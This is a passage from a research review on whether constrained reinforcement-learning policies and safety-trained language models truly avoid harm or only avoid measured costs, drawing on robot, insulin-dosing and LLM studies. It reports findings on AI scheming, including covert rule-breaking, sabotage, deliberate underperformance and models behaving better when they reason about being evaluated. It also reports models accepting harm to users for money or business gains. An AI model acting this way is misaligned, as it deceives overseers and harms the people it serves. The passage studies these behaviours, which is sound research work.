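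The result is hard to interpret, because a model may have good reason to respect an approval rule even when a particular delay has bad consequences. The same difficulty affects *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas. The models tested often ignored an instruction to minimize total harm when following it meant causing direct harm themselves. The paper suggests that they had learned which outputs scored low in safety training, but they would behave the same way if they had learned the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The robot's choice between flowers and gravel has no such moral complication, which is one advantage of simple environments.

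### Two objects in a maze

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used paired choices on a much larger scale to study how an agent's training history shapes what it pursues. Their agents navigated small mazes, which they saw as images. They earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Each object had a colour and a shape, and the goal stayed the same throughout a stage of training. An agent that always had to reach a red cross could therefore do equally well by pursuing red things, crosses, or only red crosses.

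Twelve agents were trained on one goal each, and copies of them were then trained on a second goal, which produced 96 more. Every agent then went through mazes containing two objects, and the test recorded which one it reached first, if either. The test covered all 276 pairs that can be formed from 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had pursued in training.

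Training had not prepared the agents to choose between objects, so they could have behaved erratically in these mazes. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs of objects and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.7% of cases.

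Shape generally influenced what the agents pursued more than colour did, but this depended on the training object. The agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while the agent trained on a red diamond pursued red things more than diamonds. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When two goals shared a feature, the order of training mattered. An agent trained on a red diamond before a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on the red cross alone.

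Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Training raises the goal object's value to a target, and features that the agent learns more readily get more of the increase. Suppose the target is 12 and the agent learns crosses twice as readily as it learns red or diamonds. Training on a red cross from scratch gives crosses a value of 8 and red a value of 4. Training on a red diamond first gives red and diamonds 6 each. A red cross is then already worth 6, so training on it next adds only 6, with 2 going to red and 4 to crosses, compared with the 8 that crosses get from scratch.

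The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including 190 whose training pipelines had a second, worthless object in the maze. Using only each agent's training history, the fitted model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77.3%.

If costs work the same way, a robot might learn from its penalties mostly to avoid a conspicuous marker, and learn little about avoiding the flowers. This is a guess, because the experiment used rewarded goals, one type of neural network and a single run of each training sequence. But the method would be easy to adapt. A tester could give the robot a choice between every pair from a list of marked, unmarked, planted and bare patches, and record which one it crosses.

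### New kinds of harm

All these tests can use harms that appeared in training. Another approach is to leave one kind of harm out of training and test the policy on it afterwards. Del Pinal and colleagues trained language models on 500 examples of helpfulness and 500 examples of a single kind of safety problem, either harassment or illegal acts. A request can involve several kinds of harm, so before testing on weapons, for instance, they removed harassment examples that also involved weapons.

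They compared each narrowly trained model with the same model before safety training and with one trained on many kinds of harm. Both comparisons are necessary. If a model refuses 20% of weapons requests before safety training, 50% after training on harassment alone and 80% after broad training, narrow training has produced (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or half, of the improvement from broad training.

The tester can move step by step away from the training cases, first to new wording, then to a new harm of a familiar kind, then to an unfamiliar kind of harm, and finally to a new setting such as tool use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a test of this sort. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, trained models in a narrow set of environments not to break rules in secret. It then ran 26 evaluations that differed from training in several ways. Some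 involved sabotage or deliberate underperformance, and the settings ranged from software engineering to game theory.

A policy that relies on cues should avoid harm less often as those cues disappear, even if the harm is just as obvious. A policy with an internalized constraint should keep avoiding harm for as long as it recognizes it, so the tester needs to measure recognition at every distance.

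A high rate of avoidance far from the training cases is encouraging, but it may not mean that the policy has learned to avoid harm. Requests for weapons and requests for harassment may share a secretive tone, and the policy could be responding to that tone. It may also have become more cautious about everything. Testers can check for both by including harmless cases with the same tone at each distance, which in effect repeats the four-cell test.

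### The price of restraint

A policy may avoid a harm when the reward for causing it is small but cause it when the reward is large enough. To find the threshold, a tester can raise the reward until the policy is equally likely to cause the harm or avoid it.

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) measured the price at which language models would accept inconvenience for a user. Six models, acting as personal assistants, accepted or declined offers of money on the user's behalf. The offers covered 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. A model's price was the amount at which a curve fitted to its answers crossed 50% acceptance. For an extra hour's wait, the price was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and €5.32 for GPT-4o. For an electric shock at half of the user's pain tolerance, GPT-4o's price was about €149, and Mixtral 8x22B refused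 every amount.

Mixtral also turned down €1,000 for a 10-kilometre walk, which weakens the case that it had a firm limit against causing pain. Prices also varied with wording, and GPT-4o's price for the hour's wait fell to €2.49 when the user asked for help in the first person. Most of the models rejected some offers of money for no inconvenience, and when asked why, they often described such offers as suspicious. A very large reward for a harmful act could be refused for the same reason, so a refusal at that point may have little to do with the harm.

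Offering a reward is informative only if the policy knows how much is offered. A language model can read the amount in its prompt, but a simple robot usually never observes its reward. The tester could instead make the safe route longer, if the robot can see the distance and has learned that it loses points on long routes.

One also has to measure how much extra reward it takes to make the robot cross a bed, both with and without the marker. Suppose the robot trained with a fixed λ of 5, so that each penalty cancelled 5 points of reward. If it had learned only that crossing marked beds brings this penalty, it would cross a marked bed once the shortcut was worth more than 5 extra points, and an unmarked bed for any gain at all. If it had learned to spare the flowers, it would need a similar gain to cross either bed.

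*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) is a simpler test in which language models make business decisions, choosing between an option that meets an operational goal but harms people and a safe option that performs worse. The gain from the harmful option was either 10% or 50%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Qwen models chose the harmful option more often when the gain was larger, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. All six became more cautious when the harm affected 15% of people instead of 5%. The amount of harm therefore seems to have made some difference to their choices, but two levels of gain are too few to show how much gain would lead a model to accept a given harm.

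### Training on without the cost

The tester can also remove the measured cost and continue training. If the harmful act still increases reward, the policy's final behaviour reveals little about what it had learned, because training pushes it towards that act whether it had learned to avoid harm or only to avoid measured cost.

How restraint disappears is more informative. A reward-seeking model can adjust as soon as it finds out about the change. A policy that does not reason about its grader becomes more likely to commit the harmful act only after trying it and being rewarded.

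Further training that does not favour harm can test whether restraint wears off by itself. Apollo Research reports a small effect of this kind. Training against covert rule-breaking reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o4-mini from 8.7% to 0.3%. After further training on skills such as coding, the rate rose to 0.8%.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, went further and rewarded a model for breaking a rule it had been trained to follow. They first trained gpt-oss-20b on a written constitution of five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of this second training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in the same style, compared with 82% for a copy that had never learned the constitution. By 120 steps the two rates were about equal.

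A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted for about as long as the one trained with it, so the slower start did not come specifically from that rule. Slow erosion is weak evidence that a model has internalized a constraint unless the tester includes a control of this kind.

In robotics-style tasks, it can be unclear whether a policy has forgotten a constraint or never learned it in a general form. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) describes an agent whose safety violations spiked when its task changed from operating a faucet to pressing a button. The paper attributes the spike to forgetting, but the agent may have learned only a safe way to operate faucets. Testing the agent on the button task before training it on that task would help, because violations at that stage cannot be due to forgetting.

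### Other explanations and how to check them

A policy may appear harmless because it is unable to cause the harm, or because the test cannot detect a change in its behaviour. Reblitz-Richardson checked for this by ordering each model to take the option that broke the norm. Across five models, the order shifted choices towards that option by 50 to 62 percentage points, so finding no shift under temptation would be informative. Temptation had no detectable effect on Tulu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and the study could rule out an effect much above 1 point. Someone testing whether a robot avoids flower beds could likewise check that the robot can drive over a harmless patch of the same size and roughness.

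The study also paired every scenario with a matching version without the temptation. In scenarios selected because the open model OLMo 3 sometimes gave in, it 19% of the time took an option that it had judged wrong. It did so 10% of the time in the matching versions, so about half of the apparent yielding to temptation occurred even when there was nothing to gain. The remaining difference was barely distinguishable from chance on this measure, but a finer measure based on answer probabilities did detect it.

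A policy can look safe because it is cautious about everything. Simhi and colleagues checked for this with scenarios that risked damaging only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people in 95.9% of cases, the best result in the study, but met its goal in only 12.9% of the furniture cases. GPT-4o avoided harming people in just 44.1% of cases and met its goal in 97.3% of the furniture cases. Although GPT-4o was much more harmful, it distinguished more sharply between people and furniture. The gap between how often it avoided harming people and how often it avoided damaging furniture was 41 points, compared with 9 for Claude. Claude's small gap does not prove that harm to people counted for little, because Claude was so cautious about furniture that the gap could not have exceeded 13 points.

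A language model may also behave well because it recognizes the test. Training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% in Apollo Research's evaluations, but the share of runs in which it explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. To test whether this reasoning affected its behavior, the researchers altered it and found that thinking about evaluation made o3 less likely to act covertly, so some of the improvement may have come from the increase in such reasoning. Contrastive belief tests, which give copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader wants, examine more directly how behavior depends on beliefs about evaluation.

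Language models raise a further difficulty because they are trained on text about theft and poison before safety training begins, and good behaviour on a held-out harm may come from that earlier training. Testing the model before safety training and subtracting the result removes part of the problem. Yang and colleagues did this for their cues and also tested a model trained on the same questions without tags. The web-index tag changed the search rates of these two models by only 0.1 and 1.4 points, so the 39-point effect came from training with the tag.

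Pretraining still influenced what the agents learned. When the researchers labelled the factual questions with tags that suggested programming, the tags raised web searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. The agent apparently learned a cue more readily when the cue's meaning already fitted the tool. To exclude this influence, a tester can invent a harm that appears in no text, such as damage to a fictional material, and explain it in the prompt. Brown and Young avoided the issue by starting their maze agents from random parameters.

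The table shows the results expected from each pure disposition once these checks are in place. A mixed policy's results will fall between the columns, and probes or interventions on its internal activations may help explain why.

| Test | Internalized constraint | Measured-cost avoidance | Reward-seeking | Habit tied to the training setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and cue varied separately | Avoids recognized harm with or without the cue | Avoids the cue with or without harm | Avoids whatever it expects the grader to penalize | Avoids in the familiar setting; stops in a new one |
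| Harm on one side, cue on the other | Chooses the cue | Chooses the harm | Chooses the option with the lower expected penalty | Has no stable preference outside the familiar setting |
| New kinds of harm | Holds back as long as it recognizes the harm | Holds back less as familiar cues disappear | Holds back where it expects a penalty | Depends on how familiar the setting is |
| Rising reward for harm | Similar price with and without the cue | High price with the cue, almost none without | Price follows the expected penalty | High price in the familiar setting, low elsewhere |
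| Continued training without the cost, while harm still pays | Restraint fades as harmful acts earn reward | Avoidance of the cue fades in the same way | Restraint can end as soon as the model learns of the change | Restraint fades in the setting where training continues |
| Changed beliefs about the grader | No change | No change | Behaviour follows the new belief | No change |

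## Do safe reinforcement learning policies stay safe in new environments and on new tasks?

A system that recommends insulin doses has to work for patients it wasn't trained on. Kwon and colleagues used their diabetes simulator to test whether policies trained under a cost budget on one patient also kept other patients safe. For seven of the eight training algorithms they tried, safety was clearly worse on the new patients.

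### One patient in training, nine in testing

The simulator models type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one. For each of these three cases, the researchers used every algorithm to train one policy on a single child, one on a single adolescent and one on a single adult. They then tested each policy on nine other patients over seven simulated days, whereas training episodes had lasted one day.

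The algorithms enforce the budget in different ways. For example, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag use the Lagrangian method, CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost, and PCPO moves each updated policy back towards the set of policies within budget. The researchers compared the algorithms on clinical measures instead of the training cost. These included time in range, which is the share of time that blood glucose spends between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the risk index, which rises as glucose becomes dangerously low or high.

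| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
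| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues treat a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as safe. Seven algorithms met both standards on the training patients but neither on the new ones. CPO's time in range fell by 10.6 percentage points, which means about two and a half more hours a day outside the safe range.

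PCPO is the exception only because it never learned to control glucose. Its policies kept the training patients' glucose in range for little more than a third of the time, so they had little safety to lose. Ranking the algorithms by how little safety they lost would therefore put PCPO first, even though it was the most dangerous.

### What the policy could not observe

At each step, the policy receives 14 numbers, including the current glucose reading and its trend, the insulin and carbohydrates still active in the body, the time of day, and the time since the last meal and dose. They do not include the patient's sensitivity to insulin or how fast the patient absorbs it, so two patients with the same 14 numbers can respond very differently to the same dose. The policy is a small network without a memory, so it has little chance to infer these differences from earlier responses.

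Suppose a dose lowers glucose by 60 mg/dL in the patient used for training and by 100 in a more sensitive patient. If both start at 160, the first falls to a healthy 100 and the second to a dangerous 60. Even a policy that had fully internalized the constraint against low glucose would recommend the dose for the second patient, because nothing it observes distinguishes the two.

The gap may therefore reflect missing knowledge, a narrow disposition or both. Adding insulin sensitivity to the 14 numbers would not be enough to distinguish between these explanations, because with only one training patient the added number would never vary and the policy could not learn what it means. A better test would train on many patients and let the policy observe each one's sensitivity. If safety still fell on new patients within the range covered in training, missing knowledge would be a much weaker explanation.

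### What a shield restored

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield, a separate program that checks a policy's actions while it is in use. The shield takes the policy's most probable doses, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of that action's probability. Subtracting 5 makes the action about 150 times less likely relative to the alternatives. If glucose is already below 60, the shield makes a rescue meal more likely and insulin less likely without using the forecast.

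The forecasting model adapts to each patient by combining basic glucose curves it has learned, using weights fitted to that patient's recent record. This gives the shield information about the patient's physiology that the policy lacks.

The threshold of 80 mg/dL leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If, with probability 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL over the forecast period, then an action with a forecast minimum of at least 80 keeps true glucose at or above 70 with at least the same probability. The model's typical error over two hours was about 4.4 mg/dL. This guarantee depends on the forecasts, which could fail after an unannounced meal or during acute stress. The policy can also still take actions that the shield flags, although the shield makes them unlikely.

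The gains were largest for type 2 patients with a pump, where the shield raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 points to 95.1% and PPO-Lag's by 14.2 points to 93.0%. For type 1 patients, CPO gained 4.7 points and PPO-Lag gained 8.1. For type 2 patients without a pump, they gained 5.2 and 4.5 points, but glucose also fluctuated more under PPO-Lag. The shield hardly helped PCPO, because the shield can only shift probability among actions that the policy already proposes.

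A simpler shield with fixed rules often made things worse. It responded to high glucose with large doses, which caused low glucose and triggered meals, so glucose swung back and forth. A forecast fitted to the patient therefore seems very important, which supports the explanation that the policies lacked knowledge. But the shield that used the forecast also supplied its own safety limits, so its success does not show that the policies would have used the same information well. One could test this by giving a policy the forecast as an extra observation, training it on several patients, and not overriding its actions.

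### New colours, rooms and instructions

Most of the things a household robot might break are visible, unlike insulin sensitivity. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a robot under a CMDP. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model had already learned by imitation to find, pick up and fetch objects in simulated homes, and the researchers trained it further with the Lagrangian method.

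They defined five kinds of incident, each with a cost of 1:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting something that the robot saw earlier but that is now out of view
- damaging fragile items near the one it is handling
- making a precariously placed object fall
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

The comparison model, FLaRe, had the same starting point as SafeVLA but was trained only for task success. Zhang and colleagues set SafeVLA's cost budget at 20% of FLaRe's cost. SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and SafeVLA completed slightly more tasks.

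They then changed how the homes looked by recolouring the floors, walls, doors, windows and ceilings, altering the brightness and tint of the light, and giving objects new textures. The table shows the average cost per episode.

| Task | FLaRe, normal | SafeVLA, normal | New colours | New lighting | New materials | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.36 | 1.85 | 3.10 | 2.49 | 2.98 | 3.21 |
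| Pick it up | 7.08 | 0.37 | 1.82 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Fetch it | 43.36 | 8.98 | 15.34 | 8.52 | 8.24 | 12.50 |

(For fetching under normal conditions, the paper gives both 8.98 and 8.08. The figure of 83.58% uses 8.08.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety benefits largely survive these changes, which is true when SafeVLA is compared with FLaRe's normal cost. But for finding objects, FLaRe's cost during training settled at about 11.6, which makes the budget about 2.3. SafeVLA stayed within that budget under normal conditions but exceeded it under all four changes. New colours alone raised SafeVLA's cost by two thirds on this task and nearly fivefold on picking up objects.

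SafeVLA also had lower costs than FLaRe in tests that changed more than appearance. In a separate collection of 81 types of scene, including hospitals, SafeVLA's average cost was 1.0 and FLaRe's was 10.5, with similar success rates. When the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, SafeVLA's cost on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 2.5, while FLaRe's rose from 12.4 to 41.5.

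Zhang and colleagues also gave the models tasks that were almost impossible to complete. SafeVLA's cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. They take this as a sign that the safety constraints are deeply ingrained. They also report that SafeVLA often stopped moving when it found no way to carry out the instruction. A robot that stands still incurs few costs, whether it has learned to avoid harm or only to avoid measured cost.

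*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) describes a successor to SafeVLA and reports that it reduced safety cost by an average of 57% relative to SafeVLA, with individual reductions between 21% and 74% in five environments. The paper tested robustness only to changes in colour and lighting. For a small wheeled robot, new colours raised the cost of a policy trained by the SafeVLA method from 14.6 to 22.6, and that of ShieldVLA from 6.9 to 7.8. On a navigation task in simulated homes, ShieldVLA's cost fell from 1.44 to 0.77 when both colours and lighting changed.

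Tayal and Nambi attribute this improvement to a safety estimate that becomes more conservative when images look unfamiliar and steers the policy towards recovery sooner. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the method, which uses the estimate to guide the policy only during training and runs the finished policy without it. The improvement may be real, but its cause is unclear.

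### Did the robot meet any new hazards?

The visual tests changed how familiar hazards looked, but touching a stove with a new texture still had a cost. New materials could remove part of a cue if the robot had learned to recognize stoves by their texture, but the shapes stayed the same. The published costs for these tests also combine all five kinds of incident, so they don't show whether the robot touched stoves more often.

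Zhang and colleagues tried to test for hazards outside the original list. They asked GPT-4 to look for other unsafe behaviour in records of what the models had done, then chose five new categories from its answers: misuse of electrical appliances, pointless movements such as spinning on the spot, getting stuck at doors, making objects fall, and hitting walls. None of these categories appeared under these names in the cost function. The original imitation model scored about 9.6 on the new categories combined, and SafeVLA scored 0.53.

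They present this as evidence that the model learned a general safety logic instead of memorizing five constraints. But they also found that the original cost function already covered nearly all the new violations: 95% of the pointless movements, 97% of the fallen objects, over 99% of the incidents with doors and appliances, and all the collisions with walls.

The overlap is large enough that a policy could get the same result by avoiding only measured cost. If these percentages apply to the imitation model's violations, a policy that avoided every incident with a measured cost but still committed all the others would score about 0.20 on pointless movements, roughly 5% of the imitation model's 4.33. SafeVLA scored 0.24. Across all five categories, the hypothetical policy would score about 0.26, half of SafeVLA's 0.53.

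SafeVLA may have learned to avoid some harms that its training cost did not include, but these totals provide no evidence of it. Testing this would require comparing, before and after constrained training, the number of incidents that fall only under the new categories.

In a more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues repeated the constrained training in simple one-room scenes that lacked the five kinds of hazard, then ran the usual object-finding test. The policy's cost was 5.01, compared with 1.85 after training in the full set of homes and 12.36 for FLaRe. Some caution therefore carried over to hazards that training had not been designed to include, but much less than the robot learned by training with them.

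Even this result has other explanations. The success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%, so the policy was also worse at navigating homes with several rooms, and a lost robot has more chances to hit things. The simple rooms presumably also had walls and furniture to hit. A cleaner experiment would keep the homes the same and leave out one hazard at a time.

### More robots and more obstacles

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, tested policies in more crowded environments than those used in training. Training used three robots among three obstacles, or three drones among six obstacles, and the tests used up to 21 robots or obstacles on a map of the same size. Policies trained with penalties or the Lagrangian method became increasingly unsafe as the number of robots rose. The researchers' own method kept nearly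 all robots free of collisions.

These failures are harder to attribute to missing information than those in the diabetes study, because each robot observes the relative positions and movements of the robots and obstacles within its sensing range. But avoiding one neighbour may mean moving towards another, and a policy trained with two companions gets little practice at that. A robot could be disposed to avoid every collision and still be unable to find a safe path through a crowd.

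The successful method does not rely on the learned policy for safety. A learned planner chooses a nearby point for each robot to head for, and a fixed controller converts that choice into a safe movement. For robots or obstacles i and j at positions pᵢ and pⱼ, the controller enforces:

(r + δ)² − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² ≤ 0

Here r is the minimum safe distance, and δ adds a fixed margin plus the distance needed to brake. The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed at which the two approach each other and a is the available deceleration. At an approach speed of 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it adds half a metre. The controller removes any part of the planned movement that would break this rule. The same calculation applies to each neighbour, however many there are.

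Guo and colleagues tested the parts separately. In one environment, a simple program that steered each robot straight to its goal kept 32% of the robots safe. Adding the fixed controller raised this to 98%, and adding the learned planner raised it to nearly 100%. The planner mainly improved performance, raising the share of robots that reached their goals safely from 49% to 87%. The safety that carried over to larger groups therefore came mostly from a rule that engineers wrote, so we can learn little from this result about what training can teach a policy.

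### Carrying a constraint to a new task

All these tests changed the environment but kept the task the same. Researchers can also change the task by changing the reward, for example to make the delivery robot collect litter. If they retrained the robot from scratch, it would crush more flowers while it relearned the limits. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed several ways to carry a constraint over to a new reward.

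One is a safety critic, a network that estimates how much cost will follow an action. In its usual form, it satisfies:

Q_C(s,a) = c(s,a) + γE[Q_C(s′,a′)]

The expected future cost is the cost now plus the discounted cost from the next state s′ onwards, where the policy takes action a′. On a new task, the system blocks any action whose estimated future cost exceeds a chosen limit. This can fail because the estimate assumes the robot will keep behaving as it did on the old task. A spot beside a flower bed may be safe for a robot that always turns left there to deliver parcels, but not for one that turns right to look for litter.

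ShieldVLA uses a different kind of safety critic, drawn from control theory, that avoids this problem in principle. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin, which is positive in safe states and negative when the robot violates the constraint. Leaving out the discount factor, the value of a state is:

V(s) = max over policies of the smallest ℓ that occurs from s onwards

Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from a flower bed and needs 0.7 metres to stop, with no room to turn. The margin is still 0.5, but even the best possible response leads to a margin of −0.2. The state is already unsafe, although the robot has touched no flowers and incurred no cost. The value of −0.2 depends on what the robot could do, not on its current task, so it could apply to any reward.

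Tayal and Nambi use the critic to decide how to train the policy. Where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, they train only for reward. Elsewhere, they train the policy to choose actions with a higher safety value. The finished policy runs without the critic, so any safe behavior comes from the policy itself. However, they trained a new critic and policy for each environment and did not test whether that behavior persists when the reward changes.

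The margin ℓ came from a vision-language model. For the wheeled robot, the model rated each camera image on, for example, how close the nearest obstacle was and how much room the robot had to manoeuvre. The researchers calibrated these ratings against a record of whether anything unsafe had happened in the episode. If neither the ratings nor the record covered crushed flowers, the critic would have no basis for treating them as a hazard.

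Successor features record how much of each feature a policy is expected to produce, separately from how much each feature is worth. Suppose the parcel robot's features are deliveries, minutes and crossings of marked beds. A direct route gives (1, 4, 2) and a detour gives (1, 6, 0). If each delivery adds 10 points and each minute subtracts 1, the direct route scores 6 and the detour scores 4. With a penalty of 5 per crossing, their scores become −4 and 4.

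For an urgent delivery, the penalty for each minute might rise to 4. The direct route would then score −16 and the detour −14, so the robot would still take the detour. It can calculate these scores from the same features without further training. But the features don't include crossings of unmarked beds, so a route that crushed flowers in ten of them would score the same as an otherwise identical route that crushed none.

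A system can also infer constraints from demonstrations, by looking for rewards that the demonstrators passed up. Suppose a gardener drives the robot on deliveries, where the shortcut across a bed has a reward of 10 and the way round has a reward of 8. In a common model, people choose a route with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. If the shortcut is allowed, the gardener goes round with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. The probability of going round on 20 deliveries out of 20 is then about 3 in 10¹⁹, compared with 1 if the shortcut is forbidden. A system that sees the gardener do this therefore infers a constraint, and still enforces it when the robot starts collecting litter.

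This approach can help a system learn to avoid harms that no sensor records. The gardener may avoid crushing flowers in unmarked beds, and the system can learn from that even if training never assigned the damage a cost. But this works only if the demonstrations include unmarked beds. Otherwise, the gardener's routes fit a rule about avoiding markers as well as they fit a rule about avoiding flowers.

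All three approaches transfer a cost estimate or a set of limits, which the system then enforces again on the new task. If the robot avoids flower beds while collecting litter, it may do so only because of the critic or the inferred rule. To find out whether the policy itself avoids them, researchers would have to remove the safeguard and observe the robot on the new task before any further training.

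Some policies can adapt to a new limit without retraining. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that learn from recorded data and take the remaining budget for each kind of cost as an input. After every step, the system subtracts the cost just incurred. Policies based on the standard transformer design violated the limits severely when given combinations of budgets outside their training data. The paper reports that its own design works better on such combinations.

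This ability is useful, but it applies to new budgets for familiar costs. The system must also keep measuring cost while the policy is in use. If the delivery robot has a budget of 3 left and crosses a marked bed, the input falls to 2, but if the bed is unmarked, the input stays at 3 and the policy receives no signal that anything has happened.

### Harms with no measured cost

The unmarked flower bed is the most informative case in the four-cell test that varies flowers and markers separately. The table shows how close each of these studies comes to testing that case.

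| Study | What changed after training | Did training assign a cost to the harm? | Closest cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | The patients' physiology | Yes | Flowers without a marker, but the robot cannot see the flowers |
| Zhang and colleagues, appearance | Colours, lighting and textures | Yes | Flowers with a marker that looks somewhat different |
| Zhang and colleagues, new categories | The definition of an incident | Yes, for 95–100% of the violations | Mostly flowers with a marker |
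| Tayal and Nambi | Colours and lighting | Yes | Flowers with a marker that looks somewhat different |
| Guo and colleagues | The number of robots and obstacles | Yes | More flower beds, all with markers |
| Ni and colleagues | The cost budgets | Yes | Flowers with a marker, under a new budget |

None of these studies tests a constrained policy on a recognizable harm that had no measured cost in training. Nor do any separately test cues without harm, such as a toy stove or an unbreakable vase for the household robot. The results show that constrained policies can stay partly safe when familiar hazards look different, but often become less safe. The results don't show whether the policies respond to the harm or to its cues.

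Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured harms that training had not penalized, but in policies trained without constraints. They recorded 24 robot models performing ordinary manipulation tasks and afterwards checked the recordings against eight kinds of safety rule. For example, contact forces had to stay below 200 newtons, and the robot had to avoid moving objects that weren't part of the task by more than 5 millimetres. The rules applied only where they made sense, so a robot could tilt a bottle to insert it into a wine rack.

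Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, yet broke at least one safety rule in 18–28% of their episodes. In a separate set of kitchen tasks, success rates among five models ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe episodes stayed between 49% and 52%. Being better at a task therefore did not make the models better at avoiding side effects. These results provide a baseline for constrained policies, because a policy that has learned to avoid only measured costs should handle unmeasured harms much as these models do.

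Fan and colleagues then trained one of the models to prefer safe episodes over unsafe ones, using 607 labeled pairs. Both episodes in a pair began in the same state and completed the task, but only one was safe. After this training, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average over three training runs, while task success fell by less than one percentage point. The test used new starting positions but the same safety rules as training.

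This experiment could test an unmeasured harm if the researchers left one rule, such as the one about bystander objects, out of the training labels and counted how often the trained model still broke it. They would have to remove pairs in which the unsafe episode broke both the omitted rule and another one. Otherwise, the model would still learn about the omitted harm indirectly from the labels, much as SafeVLA's original costs covered most of the new categories.

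The test would need more than the 200 episodes Fan and colleagues used. If the untrained model broke the omitted rule in 3% of episodes, 200 episodes would contain only about six violations, and a fall to three could easily happen by chance. The tasks would also have to allow a safe solution. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode by every model broke a rule, so a violation there may reflect the task more than the policy.

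## Does training a model against some harms make it avoid others?

Researchers can leave one kind of harm out of training more easily with language models than with robots, because they already sort harmful requests into categories such as harassment and cybercrime. Del Pinal and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be helpful without regard for safety. They then gave it narrow safety training that covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

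The researchers kept chemical and biological harm out of the harassment set, and misinformation out of the set on illegal acts. Two language models screened 700 candidate requests for each set. They flagged two harassment requests that overlapped with chemical and biological harm, and none of the requests about illegal acts.

### Trained on one category, tested on six

The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 240 test requests. The figures are averages over the four lists of principles the researchers used to produce the safe answers.

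| Kind of request | Before safety training | Trained on harassment | Trained on illegal acts | Trained on many kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 86% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Other dangerous or offensive content | 96% | 9% | 8% | 3% |
| Illegal acts | 93% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 27% | 20% | 9% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 32% | 15% | 12% |
| Chemical and biological harm | 98% | 39% | 9% | 10% |

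Training against one category of harm also had a large effect on other categories. Training only on harassment achieved about two thirds of broad training's improvement on chemical and biological requests. Training only on illegal acts achieved about 86% of broad training's improvement on misinformation.

Harassment training had a weaker effect on more technical harms. The model may have partly learned to react to the tone of requests to hurt someone, or it may have failed to recognize some technical requests as harmful. The study did not test whether it recognized them.

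The 9% for chemical and biological harm after training on illegal acts looks even better, but the researchers screened that training set only for misinformation. One test request in the chemical and biological category is about where to buy party drugs, and the 500 training requests about illegal acts could easily include similar ones.

The four constitutions, or lists of principles, are based on different ethical views: judging acts by their consequences, forbidding certain acts whatever their benefits, emphasizing good character, and serving human authority. The constitution based on authority gave the weakest results. After harassment training with it, the model still answered 35.8% of all test requests harmfully, compared with 18.5–22.8% for the other three.

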